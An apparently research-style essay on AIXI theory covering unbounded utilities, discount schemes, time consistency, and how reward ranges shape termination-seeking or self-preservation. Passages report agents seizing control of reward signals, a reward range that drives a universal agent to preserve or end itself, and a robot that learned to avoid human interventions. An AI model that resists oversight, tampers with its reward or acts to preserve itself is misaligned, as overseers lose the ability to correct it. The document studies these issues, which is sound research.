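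The agent could have an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite under de Blanc's illustrative prior, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. Under AIXI's weights, the expected value is infinite. The sequences that encode b-bit numbers have a combined weight of at least a constant divided by b², and most of them have a complexity of about b. Together they contribute at least a constant times 1/b, and the sum of 1/b over all b is infinite. The expected value of some slower-growing uncomputable utility would still converge. But no program could then compute lower bounds on that utility that rise without limit, so a designer could never write a procedure that, for any given utility level, finds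 a history certain to exceed it.

Utility could also depend on something other than percepts. De Blanc calls his own assumption that it depends on percepts philosophically questionable, because it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) develops an alternative in which the agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model, much as Hibbard judges that his dogs are resting happily in the kitchen when he can't see them. Hibbard wants to stop agents from tampering with their own observations to get a high score. The approach doesn't work in arbitrary environments, because the designer must describe in advance what the agent should look for in the model, such as people or pollution levels.

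Changing what utility depends on doesn't by itself make expected utility converge, because a short program can describe a world with 4ⁿ happy dogs as easily as one that gives 4ⁿ rewards. Hibbard avoids the problem because his utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1 and his discount weights have a finite sum. A commenter in the online discussion *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* argued that a utility function on outcomes reduces to one on percepts, since the agent can judge outcomes only by its percepts.

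The third remedy is to consider fewer environments. That discussion includes an attempt to refute de Blanc with a list of worlds in which the ith has a probability of 3/4ⁱ and a utility of at most 2ⁱ, so the expected utility is at most 3. The proposer conceded when others explained that the theorem requires a positive probability for every computable function that fits the data, not just for those on a convenient list. Still, the example shows that expectations can converge if the agent drops most hypotheses. The agent is then no longer universal, and Leike and Hutter note that agents of this kind typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses.

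Dropping the long programs isn't a satisfactory compromise. If the agent considers the environments that give reward for 4ⁿ steps only up to some largest n, their total contribution is finite, but nearly three-quarters of it comes from the environment with the largest n. The value of a policy would then depend mostly on the designer's choice of cutoff.

Someone could also keep every hypothesis but change the weights. One participant in the discussion suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by the utility it predicts, so that large prizes become proportionally less likely. Another thought that de Blanc's result is easy to oversell, because it requires a computable positive lower bound on the probability of each program that turns out to be a valid hypothesis. Weights based on program length meet this condition, since anyone can measure a program's length without running it, but weights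 based on predicted utility don't, because a program that runs forever never outputs its prediction. Weighting by utility works mathematically, but it makes the agent's beliefs depend on what it wants.

### Why a bound is not enough for a best policy

A bound makes every expected utility finite, but it doesn't guarantee that one policy is best. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter show this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a general utility function on histories. The percepts need not contain rewards. They are motivated partly by safety, because an agent that maximises an external reward signal might try to seize control of it. Designers may therefore prefer an agent whose goals they can specify directly.

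Their example is a variant of Hutter's problem about when to act. The agent doesn't discount, and acting for the first time at step t earns 1 − 1/t, so waiting one more step is always better and no policy is best. Because the reward is bounded, some policies are still nearly best. For example, an agent that acts at step 1,000 earns 0.001 less than the limit of 1. The undiscounted agent that could earn k by waiting k steps had no nearly best policy, because its reward had no upper limit.

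The trouble comes from a jump in utility. The history in which the agent never acts and one in which it first acts at step 1,000,000 agree for 999,999 steps, but their utilities are 0 and 0.999999. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition rules out such jumps by requiring histories that agree for long enough to have nearly equal utilities. The proof for discounted rewards then applies, so a best policy exists.

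With finite sets of actions and percepts, any continuous utility function on endless histories is bounded. If it had no upper limit, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps would lead to histories with arbitrarily high utility. After that step, at least one of the possible second steps would do the same, and so on forever. Together these steps form a single history, which has some finite utility, say 50. Continuity requires all histories that match this one for long enough to have utilities close to 50, but however long the match, some of them have utilities above a million. The same argument rules out a utility without a lower limit. The argument fails if infinitely many percepts are possible. For example, if an agent's utility equals a whole number that it reads in its first percept, its utility function is continuous but has no bound.

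Continuity also requires the distant future to matter less and less. With finite alphabets, for any margin such as 0.01, there is a number of steps after which nothing the agent does can change its utility by more than that margin. A continuous utility function therefore has something like an effective horizon, even if it has no discount factor. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but a best policy can exist without it. Armstrong's agent, which values only choosing action a forever, has a discontinuous utility function, but its best policy is to always choose a. Wyeth and Hutter's example has no best policy because utility drops in the limit, where waiting forever is much worse than the long waits that approach it.

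### Goals that no real number can express

In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) objects to all real-valued rewards, bounded or not. If each real number in an endless sequence exceeds the one before by at least some fixed amount, the sequence eventually passes every real number. Some things we might want to measure lack this property. There could be an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. Real-valued rewards cannot keep a fixed minimum gap between each song and the next and still rank that other song above the whole series. For readers who doubt that beauty works this way, Alexander offers mathematical theories ranked by logical strength, which do have this structure.

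He also considers the reply that a large finite reward can replace an infinite one. Suppose a red button always pays 1, and a blue button pays an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and otherwise nothing. If the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, an agent that learns the pattern will eventually switch to red, because the wait for the next blue reward grows beyond a million presses. With γ = 0.99 it would switch much sooner, when the wait reached 1,024 presses. Alexander concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce artificial general intelligence. He suggests learning from comparisons instead of numbers, or using rewards from a number system with infinite values, such as the surreal numbers, though he hesitates to call these practical.

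His point about gaps is correct, but an agent can rank outcomes without fixed gaps. Rewards of 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the songs, and 1 for the best, put them all in the right order. However, as Alexander recognises, the differences become tiny, so small measurement errors can hide them.

The infinite gaps also conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which requires that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and worst is as good as the middle one. Alexander cites a cancer treatment problem in which a designer wants to give the patient's death an infinitely negative reward. With that reward, a robotic surgeon would refuse any operation that raised the risk of death by even one in a billion, however much pain it relieved. Patients accept such small risks, so a large finite penalty describes their preferences better.

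Infinite rewards would make the problem worse for AIXI. Under the universal prior, every policy would have some chance of an infinite reward, so finite rewards would matter only when the infinite parts of two policies' expected rewards were equal. The infinite parts would also need a bound, because a short program can describe 4ⁿ infinite rewards as easily as 4ⁿ finite ones.

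## How does the choice of horizon and discount change what a universal agent does?

AIXI has a best policy whenever rewards are bounded and the time weights have a finite sum. Many sequences of weights meet that condition and so keep utility bounded, but they lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent's left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Its right lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks the bad case is 1,000 times as likely as the good one. One pull of the right lever would show which case holds, but in the bad case the agent would lose 0.5 of reward. An agent that discounts by γ = 0.99 per step never pulls the right lever, while one that weights the reward at step t by 1/(t(t + 1)) first pulls it at about step 2,000.

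The two agents differ in the share of the remaining discount weight that falls on the current step. For the first agent the share is always 1 per cent, so the test is worth making only if the bad case is less than 100 times as likely as the good one. For the second agent the share is 1/(t + 1), which shrinks with age. The test becomes worthwhile for this agent at about step 1,000, and the gain, measured from the start of the agent's life, is largest at about step 2,000.

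### How far ahead the agent looks

Write wₜ for the weight on the reward at step t, and Wₖ for the sum of the weights from step k onwards. In these terms, the ε-effective horizon from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* is, for an agent at step k, the smallest number of steps h for which

Wₖ₊ₕ / Wₖ ≤ ε.

If rewards are between 0 and 1, those beyond the horizon can change the agent's value by at most a fraction ε of the maximum it could still collect.

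For a constant discount factor, Wₖ is γᵏ/(1 − γ) and the ratio is γʰ, so the horizon does not depend on the agent's age. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps.

With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), Wₖ is exactly 1/k. The ratio Wₖ₊ₕ/Wₖ is then k/(k + h), which falls to 0.01 when h = 99k, so the agent's horizon is 99 times its age. At step 5 it already looks further ahead than the agent with γ = 0.99, and at step 1,000 its horizon is 99,000 steps. Weights of 1/t² give nearly the same result once the agent is more than a few steps old. The horizon is about 9 times the agent's age with weights of 1/t³, and about 10,000 times with weights of 1/t^1.5.

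The multiple also depends on ε. Hutter uses ε = 1/2, which makes the horizon under the discount 1/(t(t + 1)) equal to the agent's age. He finds this appealing because people of age k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

The table compares six schemes for an agent that has reached step k.

| Scheme | Weight on the reward at step t | Effective horizon at step k, for ε = 0.01 | Time-consistent? | Known fault |
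|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | 99 per cent of the remaining steps | Yes | The designer must know m in advance |
| Moving horizon H | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | 0.99H, rounded up | No | The agent can postpone a reward forever |
| Geometric | γᵗ | 459 for γ = 0.99 | Yes | Some tasks always need a longer horizon |
| Power | t^(−β), with β above 1 | about 99k for β = 2 | Yes | A young agent is short-sighted |
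| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | none, because the weights have an infinite sum | No | The agent reverses its own plans |
| Complexity-based | 2^(−K(t)) | no computable function of k bounds it | Yes | No program can compute the weights |

With a fixed lifetime, the agent's horizon shrinks as the end approaches, and the agent values early and late rewards equally. Geometric discounting has no explicit end date, but Hutter points out that it still builds in a time-scale. A horizon of 5 moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess, and whatever discount factor γ the designer picks, some task needs a longer horizon.

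Power discounting needs no such time-scale. If an engineer cuts each time step to a tenth of its length, the agent's age in steps and its horizon in steps both grow tenfold, so the horizon in seconds stays the same. But the horizon depends on when the clock started. Resetting the clock at step 10,000 would cut the horizon from 990,000 steps to about 100, however much the agent had learned.

The last row is Hutter's proposal to use Kolmogorov complexity as the discount. K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number t, and the weights 2^(−K(t)) add up to at most 1. They shrink so slowly overall that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. They are also uneven. Step 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰, has a short description, so it gets more weight than most nearby steps, and the agent would value a reward more if it arrived then. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement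 Learning* excludes such weights by assuming a computable discount, because otherwise no program could approximate the agent's values.

### When an agent keeps to its plans

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, some of the same people prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. With κ = 0.2 per day, an agent values $100 in 30 days at 14.3 and $110 in 31 days at 15.3, so it plans to wait. After 30 days, it values the $100 at 100 and the $110, now one day away, at 91.7, so it takes the $100.

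Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different list of weights at every age and give an exact test for which schemes avoid such reversals. A scheme is time-consistent, meaning that the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans in every environment, if and only if, for every k, the weights it uses at step k are a constant multiple of its step 1 weights from step k onwards.

Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change which policy scores highest, so an agent whose weights change only in this way is consistent. The converse also holds. An agent can be offered a choice between one reward at step 10 and another at step 20, sized so that it is indifferent at step 1. If the agent is consistent, it must still be indifferent at step 5, so the ratio between the two weights is the same at both ages. This holds for every pair of later steps, so all the weights must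 have changed by the same factor.

Economists usually assume that a reward's weight depends only on the delay until it arrives. Among such schemes, only geometric discounting is time-consistent, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. At step 1, the rewards at steps 2 and 3 have delays of 1 and 2. At step 2, the same rewards have delays of 0 and 1. Consistency requires the ratio of their weights to be the same in both cases, and repeating the argument one step at a time shows that the ratio between successive weights is always the same. A moving horizon and hyperbolic discounting depend only on delay but aren't geometric, so both are time-inconsistent.

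Power discounting is time-consistent because each weight is attached to a fixed time step. With weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), an agent prefers a reward of 0.5 at step 10 to a reward of 1 at step 20, but it prefers 1 at step 120 to 0.5 at step 110. It has both preferences from the start and never revises them, so it correctly expects to become more patient with age.

Raising γ as the agent ages does not achieve the same effect if the agent at each age applies its current γ to the whole future. An agent that uses γ = 0.9 at step 1 and γ = 0.99 at step 100 gives the same two future rewards different relative weights at those two steps. The power-discounted agent's weights also imply a rising factor, about 0.83 between steps 10 and 11 and about 0.98 between steps 100 and 101, but the factor for each step is fixed in advance.

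Time consistency matters for bounded utility because a utility function has to represent all of an agent's choices. A time-consistent agent with bounded rewards and summable weights maximises one bounded utility function throughout its life. An agent with a moving horizon of H steps has an objective bounded by H at every step, but its objectives at different steps conflict, so no single utility function on histories represents its choices over its whole life.

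### The agent that never collects

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can move right or up at each step. Moving right gives no reward. Moving up gives a reward that grows the longer the agent waits, from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. After moving up, the agent gets no further reward.

Suppose the agent counts only the rewards at the current step and the next one. At step 1 it can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it moves right, planning to move up next. At step 2 it can collect 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it moves right again. It does this forever and collects nothing, the worst result the environment allows. An agent with γ = 0.99 eventually stops delaying, as it does in Hutter's similar problem, and collects about 0.9.

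This agent has a best plan at every step but abandons it one step later, whereas the undiscounted agent had no best policy because a longer delay was always better. Bounding this agent's rewards doesn't help, because they are all already below 1.

Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also have moving horizons, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble of this kind is rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that small inconsistencies do little harm. An agent's loss from changing its mind, measured by its step-1 weights, is at most a sum of the differences between the lists of weights it uses at different ages. If an agent with γ = 0.99 ignores everything more than 1,000 steps ahead, the bound is less than 0.01, out of a possible return of about 99. Rounding errors are harmless for the same reason. For the two-step agent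 the bound is 4, which is uninformative because that agent can never lose more than 2 by its step-1 weights.

An agent that knows its discount weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. In another of their examples, the agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and then choose between two continuations: 3 at once, or 1 followed by 3. At step 1, its weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8, and taking 1, then 1, then 3 is worth 9. A naive agent therefore takes the 1, planning to wait for the later 3. At step 2, however, its weights on the two remaining steps are 3 and 1, so it takes 3 at once and ends up with a total of 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at step 1.

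The game can have more than one solution. A solution is a policy from which no single self gains by departing alone, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one always exists under their assumptions. The growing-payment example has exactly two solutions. Each self should collect if and only if the next self would wait, so either the selves at odd steps collect or those at even steps do. The agent collects 1/2 at step 1 under the first solution and 2/3 at step 2 under the second. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to choose consistent weights.

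### Discounting in a simulated agent

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several discounts in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator of universal agents. They gave the agent full knowledge of its environment, so that differences in behaviour would come from discounting and planning rather than learning. The agent had two actions. One gave an immediate reward of 4 and returned the agent to the start. The other gave no reward for five steps in a row and 1,000 on the sixth. The agent chose its actions by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead, and each run lasted 200 steps.

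With geometric discounting, the agent always followed the plan it had made one step earlier. When γ was 0.4 or less, it always took the reward of 4, for a total of 792. When γ was 0.6 or more, it always walked to the large reward and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to sampling errors.

In tests of hyperbolic discounting with κ from 1.0 to 3.0, the agent followed its earlier plans at every setting except κ = 1.8, where all 200 of its actions broke the previous plan. At each step it planned to collect the reward of 4 once more and then walk to the reward of 1,000. Because it made the same plan again at the next step, it never set out, and it finished with a total reward of 792, the same as a short-sighted agent.

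With power discounting at β = 1.01, the agent took the small reward of 4 every time for about 100 steps. It then began to walk occasionally to the large reward of 1,000, taking fewer and fewer small rewards in between, until it went for the large reward every time. It earned a total reward of 15,412 and took no inconsistent actions.

These patterns match the theory qualitatively, but the printed formulas do not predict them at the settings where they appear. With β = 1.01, the reward of 1,000 six steps ahead is worth about 164 at step 1, while six rewards of 4 are worth about 10, so an exact planner would be far-sighted from the start. For the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8, setting out at once is worth about 100 and waiting one step about 89, so the formula does not predict procrastination. It does predict endless procrastination at κ = 10, where the values are 19.6 and 20.4. The search method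 or the code probably explains the discrepancy. The runs show that these behaviours can occur, but the exact thresholds should be given little weight.

The theory does predict the direction of change in the power-discounted agent. A reward five steps away has about 16 per cent of the weight of an immediate one at step 1, and 95 per cent at step 100.

### When average and discounted value agree

A growing horizon also affects how discounting relates to average reward, the other common way of keeping values finite. For an endless stream of rewards between 0 and 1, Hutter takes the discounted value of the rewards from step k onwards and divides it by the remaining weight Wₖ to keep it between 0 and 1. He then compares the limit of this value, as k goes to infinity, with the long-run average reward. He assumes that the weights have a finite sum and never increase.

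If both limits exist, they are equal. This holds for every such discount and every stream, including streams from environments that never settle down or that punish a mistake forever. But one limit can exist without the other, and which one depends on how fast the effective horizon grows:

- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, then the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does.
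- If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, then the average has a limit whenever the discounted value does.

Power discounts meet both conditions, so under them one limit exists exactly when the other does. Geometric discounting has a constant horizon and meets only the second condition. Weights of 1/(t ln² t) meet only the first, because they shrink so slowly that at step k, half of the remaining weight lies beyond about step k².

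Three reward streams of 0s and 1s show the differences. In the second, each run of equal rewards is one step longer than the last (1, 00, 111, 0000 and so on). In the third, each run is twice as long as the last.

| Stream | Average | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Discounted, 1/(t(t + 1)) | Discounted, 1/(t ln² t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | alternates between 0.5025 and 0.4975 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
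| Runs one step longer each time | 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs twice as long each time | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

The second stream shows why a fixed horizon causes trouble. Its 459th run consists of 1s and begins at step 105,112. At that step, the agent with γ = 0.99 puts almost all its weight on this run, so its value is above 0.99. When the next run begins, its value is below 0.01. At the same step, 105,112, an agent with weights of 1/(t(t + 1)) spreads half of its remaining weight over the next 105,112 steps, which contain nearly 200 runs, so the 1s and 0s almost balance.

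Hutter's proof rewrites the discounted value as a mixture of running averages. If Uⱼ is the average of the first j rewards, the discounted value at step k equals

[Σ (wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁) × j × Uⱼ − wₖ × (k − 1) × Uₖ₋₁] / Wₖ,

where the sum runs over all j from k onwards. The second term removes the rewards that came before step k. Its size relative to the result is about k × wₖ/Wₖ. For a power discount this stays below a fixed number, so if the averages settle, the discounted value settles too. For γ = 0.99 it is k/100, which is 100 at step 10,000. The formula then subtracts one large number from another, and small movements in the running average can produce large movements in the value.

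The theorem applies only to weights that never increase. Without this condition, the discounted value can differ from the average reward. For example, if the rewards are 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps, a discount that gives odd steps no weight yields a value of 0, while the average is 1/2. So the theorem doesn't cover the complexity-based weights, which rise and fall with the complexity of the time step.

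Even when the two measures agree, an agent with a fixed γ can fall short of the best possible average. If the untested right lever in the earlier example actually gives a reward of 1, the agent with γ = 0.99 still pulls left forever. Its average and its discounted value are both 0.5, although it could have averaged 1. Hutter reports that under power discounting the optimal agent overcomes this in such lever problems, and also in environments where every mistake is recoverable, because its value eventually approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. He therefore favours power discounting.

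### What later theory requires

More recent guarantees can depend on a limit on the horizon, which power discounting gives up. AIXI models its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that has no such model and directly predicts its own future return for each available action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it occasionally explores at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible in every environment of a given class. They assume that the true distribution of the agent's returns is among the hypotheses AIQI considers.

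The proof uses geometric discounting, and the agent's settings depend on the discount factor γ. For γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the sufficient conditions are that the agent explores at random at most once in 10,000 steps and predicts returns over 917 steps. The agent learns from its past returns, but it knows each one only after those 917 steps. It therefore records returns at intervals. The proof requires intervals of at least 1,307 steps, which are long enough to allow analysis of what the agent might do in the meantime.

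A fixed interval is enough only if the horizon stays within it. Kim and Lee extend the result to other consistent discounts, provided the ratio of each weight to the previous one eventually stays below some number less than 1. The weights then shrink at least geometrically, so the effective horizon is bounded at all ages. For weights of 1/t², the ratio approaches 1 (it is 0.98 at step 100) and the horizon grows without bound, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Another proof might cover them, since Kim and Lee show that the condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

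Designers could try to avoid choosing discount weights by considering only environments whose total reward is already limited. Lattimore and Hutter call this elegant, because an environment can express far more complicated preferences about timing than a list of weights can. An explicit discount, however, lets the designer directly control how short-sighted the agent is.

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter, still leaves the designer to supply the weights. It presents Bayesian updating and the universal prior as justified from first principles, but it finds no unique best way to trade early rewards against late ones in tasks without a fixed end. AIXI is therefore not fully defined for these tasks until someone picks a discounting scheme. Axioms about rational preference might narrow the options, but the theory of AIXI doesn't contain them. As a result, two versions of AIXI with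 the same prior and the same experience can differ in whether they pull an untested lever, and each is optimal by its own weights.

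## Does it matter whether rewards run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0?

The choice makes no difference if every history goes on forever, but it can reverse an agent's decisions if some histories end. Both intervals bound the return equally well. At γ = 0.99, the return lies between 0 and 100 if rewards run from 0 to 1, and between −100 and 0 if they run from −1 to 0.

Over an endless history, adding a constant c to every reward changes the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of the additions. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, as it does under any positive affine transformation of utility.

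If a history lasts only T steps, the total addition is

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which depends on T. For c = −1 and γ = 0.99, a history of 10 steps loses 9.6, one of 100 steps loses 63.4, and an endless one loses 100. The change therefore favours policies that end early.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.3 at every step forever, while the right lever gives 0.9 once and then the machine stops for good. At γ = 0.99, always pulling left has a discounted return of 30, and pulling right has a return of 0.9. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the returns become −70 for left and −0.1 for right, so the agent now pulls right and stops the machine.

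Adding c to every reward changes the return of a history that ends after T steps by c/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × c/(1 − γ). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second acts as a single payment of −c/(1 − γ) when the history ends. With γ = 0.99, shifting rewards from 0–1 to −1–0 therefore affects choices exactly as a prize of 100 for ending would, and 100 is the most the agent could have earned by continuing forever under the original rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are better, because it multiplies every return by the same factor.

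### Why AIXI's beliefs leave room for an ending

AIXI's environments can end because some programs in its mixture stop producing percepts. For example, a program might give a reward of 1 per step while it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so AIXI's designer cannot remove the ones that stop.

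This is the source of the semimeasure loss in AIXI's beliefs. If the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts add up to 0.9, the loss at that point in the history is 0.1. (A semimeasure is a probability distribution whose total may fall short in this way.)

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. The agent needs a new percept before it can take its next action, so if none comes it can never act again, which they call death.

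"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" models AIXI's probability of death as the amount by which the total probability of its possible next percepts falls short of 1. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises expected discounted reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. The absorbing state adds only 0 to the expected return, so every policy keeps its value. AIXI therefore acts as if death gave a reward of 0 forever, although its definition doesn't assign death a value.

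Two theorems apply to an agent that knows its environment and has at least one available action whose value is not 0. If rewards are bounded and non-negative, as in the range from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death, which is worth 0. The agent therefore never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because another action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one exists, because everything else is worth less than 0. Even if the range from −1 to 0 includes 0 itself, no outcome is better than death. Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range determines the strength of a universal agent's drive to preserve itself.

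They tentatively suggest a safety device based on this result, in which an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, rather than go on improving itself. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be a hazard, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. How competent the agent was when it stopped would also depend on how difficult it was to destroy itself, not on how dangerous it had become.

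AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, and the estimate falls as it survives. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments with the same percepts, one that has a 10 per cent chance of ending at each step and one that never ends. After 50 steps without an ending, the dangerous environment has about 0.5 per cent of the weight of the safe one, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. AIXI can never observe its own death, so no experience can raise that ratio. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimated chance of death along the path AIXI actually takes shrinks to 0, even if the true chance does not.

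The reward range can affect how AIXI treats actions it has not tried. If jumping off a cliff means certain death and AIXI never jumps, its experience fits the deadly environment and the safe one equally well, so it keeps some belief that jumping would kill it. That belief counts against jumping if rewards run from 0 to 1, but in favour of it if they run from −1 to 0.

### A worked example with a risky action

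In most decisions, termination is possible but not certain. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a one-half chance of terminating before the reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

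Always taking action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and that step also has weight 2⁻ᵗ, so the policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The agent should choose action 1.

The table shows what happens when a designer adds the same constant to both rewards.

| Constant added | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
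|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1/2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

The preference flips when the rewards are shifted by −1/2, although both are still positive. An agent can become reckless without negative rewards, because any downward shift makes survival less valuable relative to the difference between the actions' rewards.

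*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives an identity that explains the pattern. When a process may end at any step, adding a constant to every reward changes a policy's value by that constant times the policy's probability of surviving to a randomly chosen step. Value here is scaled so that the discount weights sum to 1, and the random step is drawn with those weights, so it is step 1 with probability 1/2, step 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The survival probability is 1 for the cautious policy (action 1) and 1/3 for the risky policy (action 2), so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the cautious policy's value by 1 and the risky policy's by only 1/3.

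Engineers who want a robot to save effort often write the reward as 1 minus a penalty for effort. In an endless task, adding the 1 doesn't change which behavior is best. Milosevic and colleagues point out that if the process can end, the 1 becomes an incentive to survive. They use this reward to train a simulated human figure with 90 muscles to walk, so they don't need to tune a separate survival incentive.

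### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program in the mixture that stops predicting may just be a poor predictor, and the world may continue after it stops. Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. AIXI's beliefs then correspond to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

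An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into one value. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1. For such beliefs, it gives the lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set. In effect, it assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

In the two-action example, the lowest reward the environment can give is 1, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, compared with 2/3 under the death reading. Action 2 is now better than action 1, because even the worst case gives as much reward as action 1 does.

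This reading also removes the effect of the shift. If the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, the worst reward also falls by 3, so action 2 is worth −5/3 and action 1 is worth −2. The difference is still 1/3, as it would be after any other shift. An agent with rewards from −1 to 0 assigns the missing probability a reward of −1 at every step, so it has no reason to seek out endings.

For the usual rewards from 0 to 1, the choice between the ignorance and death readings doesn't matter. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards are never negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral equals AIXI's standard value, since worst-case ignorance and death both mean a reward of 0 forever.

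The paper does not claim that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism. Another option is Solomonoff's normalisation, which roughly ignores programs that have stopped predicting and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Applied directly to the example, it removes the risk and makes action 2 worth 2. Action 2 is therefore worth 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on how the designer interprets the missing probability.

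### Survival bonuses and living costs

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions, also uses the death-state convention. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a standard software interface for training environments, states that termination is usually represented by an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

Walking robots typically lose reward for using too much torque or moving jerkily, and an untrained robot earns little to offset these penalties. Falling over ends the episode and the penalties with it, so designers often add a survival bonus, a constant positive reward for every step before the episode ends. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) and *HuMBLE* (2026), which is on humanoid movement, both include one so that the robot doesn't seek early termination, which the former describes as a problem at the beginning of training. Designers can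 also stop the reward for any step from falling below 0, so that ending early never gives more reward than continuing. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports such a floor in a benchmark with a four-legged robot.

A negative reward at every step can encourage an agent to end the episode early. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) uses a learned "fear" signal to keep an agent away from dangerous states. In one version the signal was slightly negative at every step, which made ending the game the best policy even for an agent that could find the goal.

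*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) describes a similar failure in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. Once it has collected most achievements, little reward remains, and because of discounting, the penalty for losing a health point outweighs the reward for recovering it later. Walking into lava ends the episode with no negative reward. The trained agent ended 69 per cent of 10,000 test episodes by doing so.

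The agent's estimate of its future reward was negative just before it entered the lava in about 72 per cent of cases. The rest may have been accidents or errors of estimation. A penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour and raised the success rate on the two hardest achievements, although it would also discourage accidents. At γ = 0.99, the penalty has the same effect on choices as adding about 0.02 to every reward.

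Ending an episode can act as a penalty even if the designer gives none. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can stop a robot that is about to make a mistake. These interventions carried no penalty, but when training treated each one as a true ending, the robot's success rate collapsed because it learned to avoid interventions above all else, so as not to lose all later reward.

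### When the rewards are learned from an expert

In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns to copy an expert without being given the task's reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that resemble the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and another is log D, which is always negative. Both encourage imitation, but the first also encourages the agent to prolong episodes, while the second encourages it to end them early.

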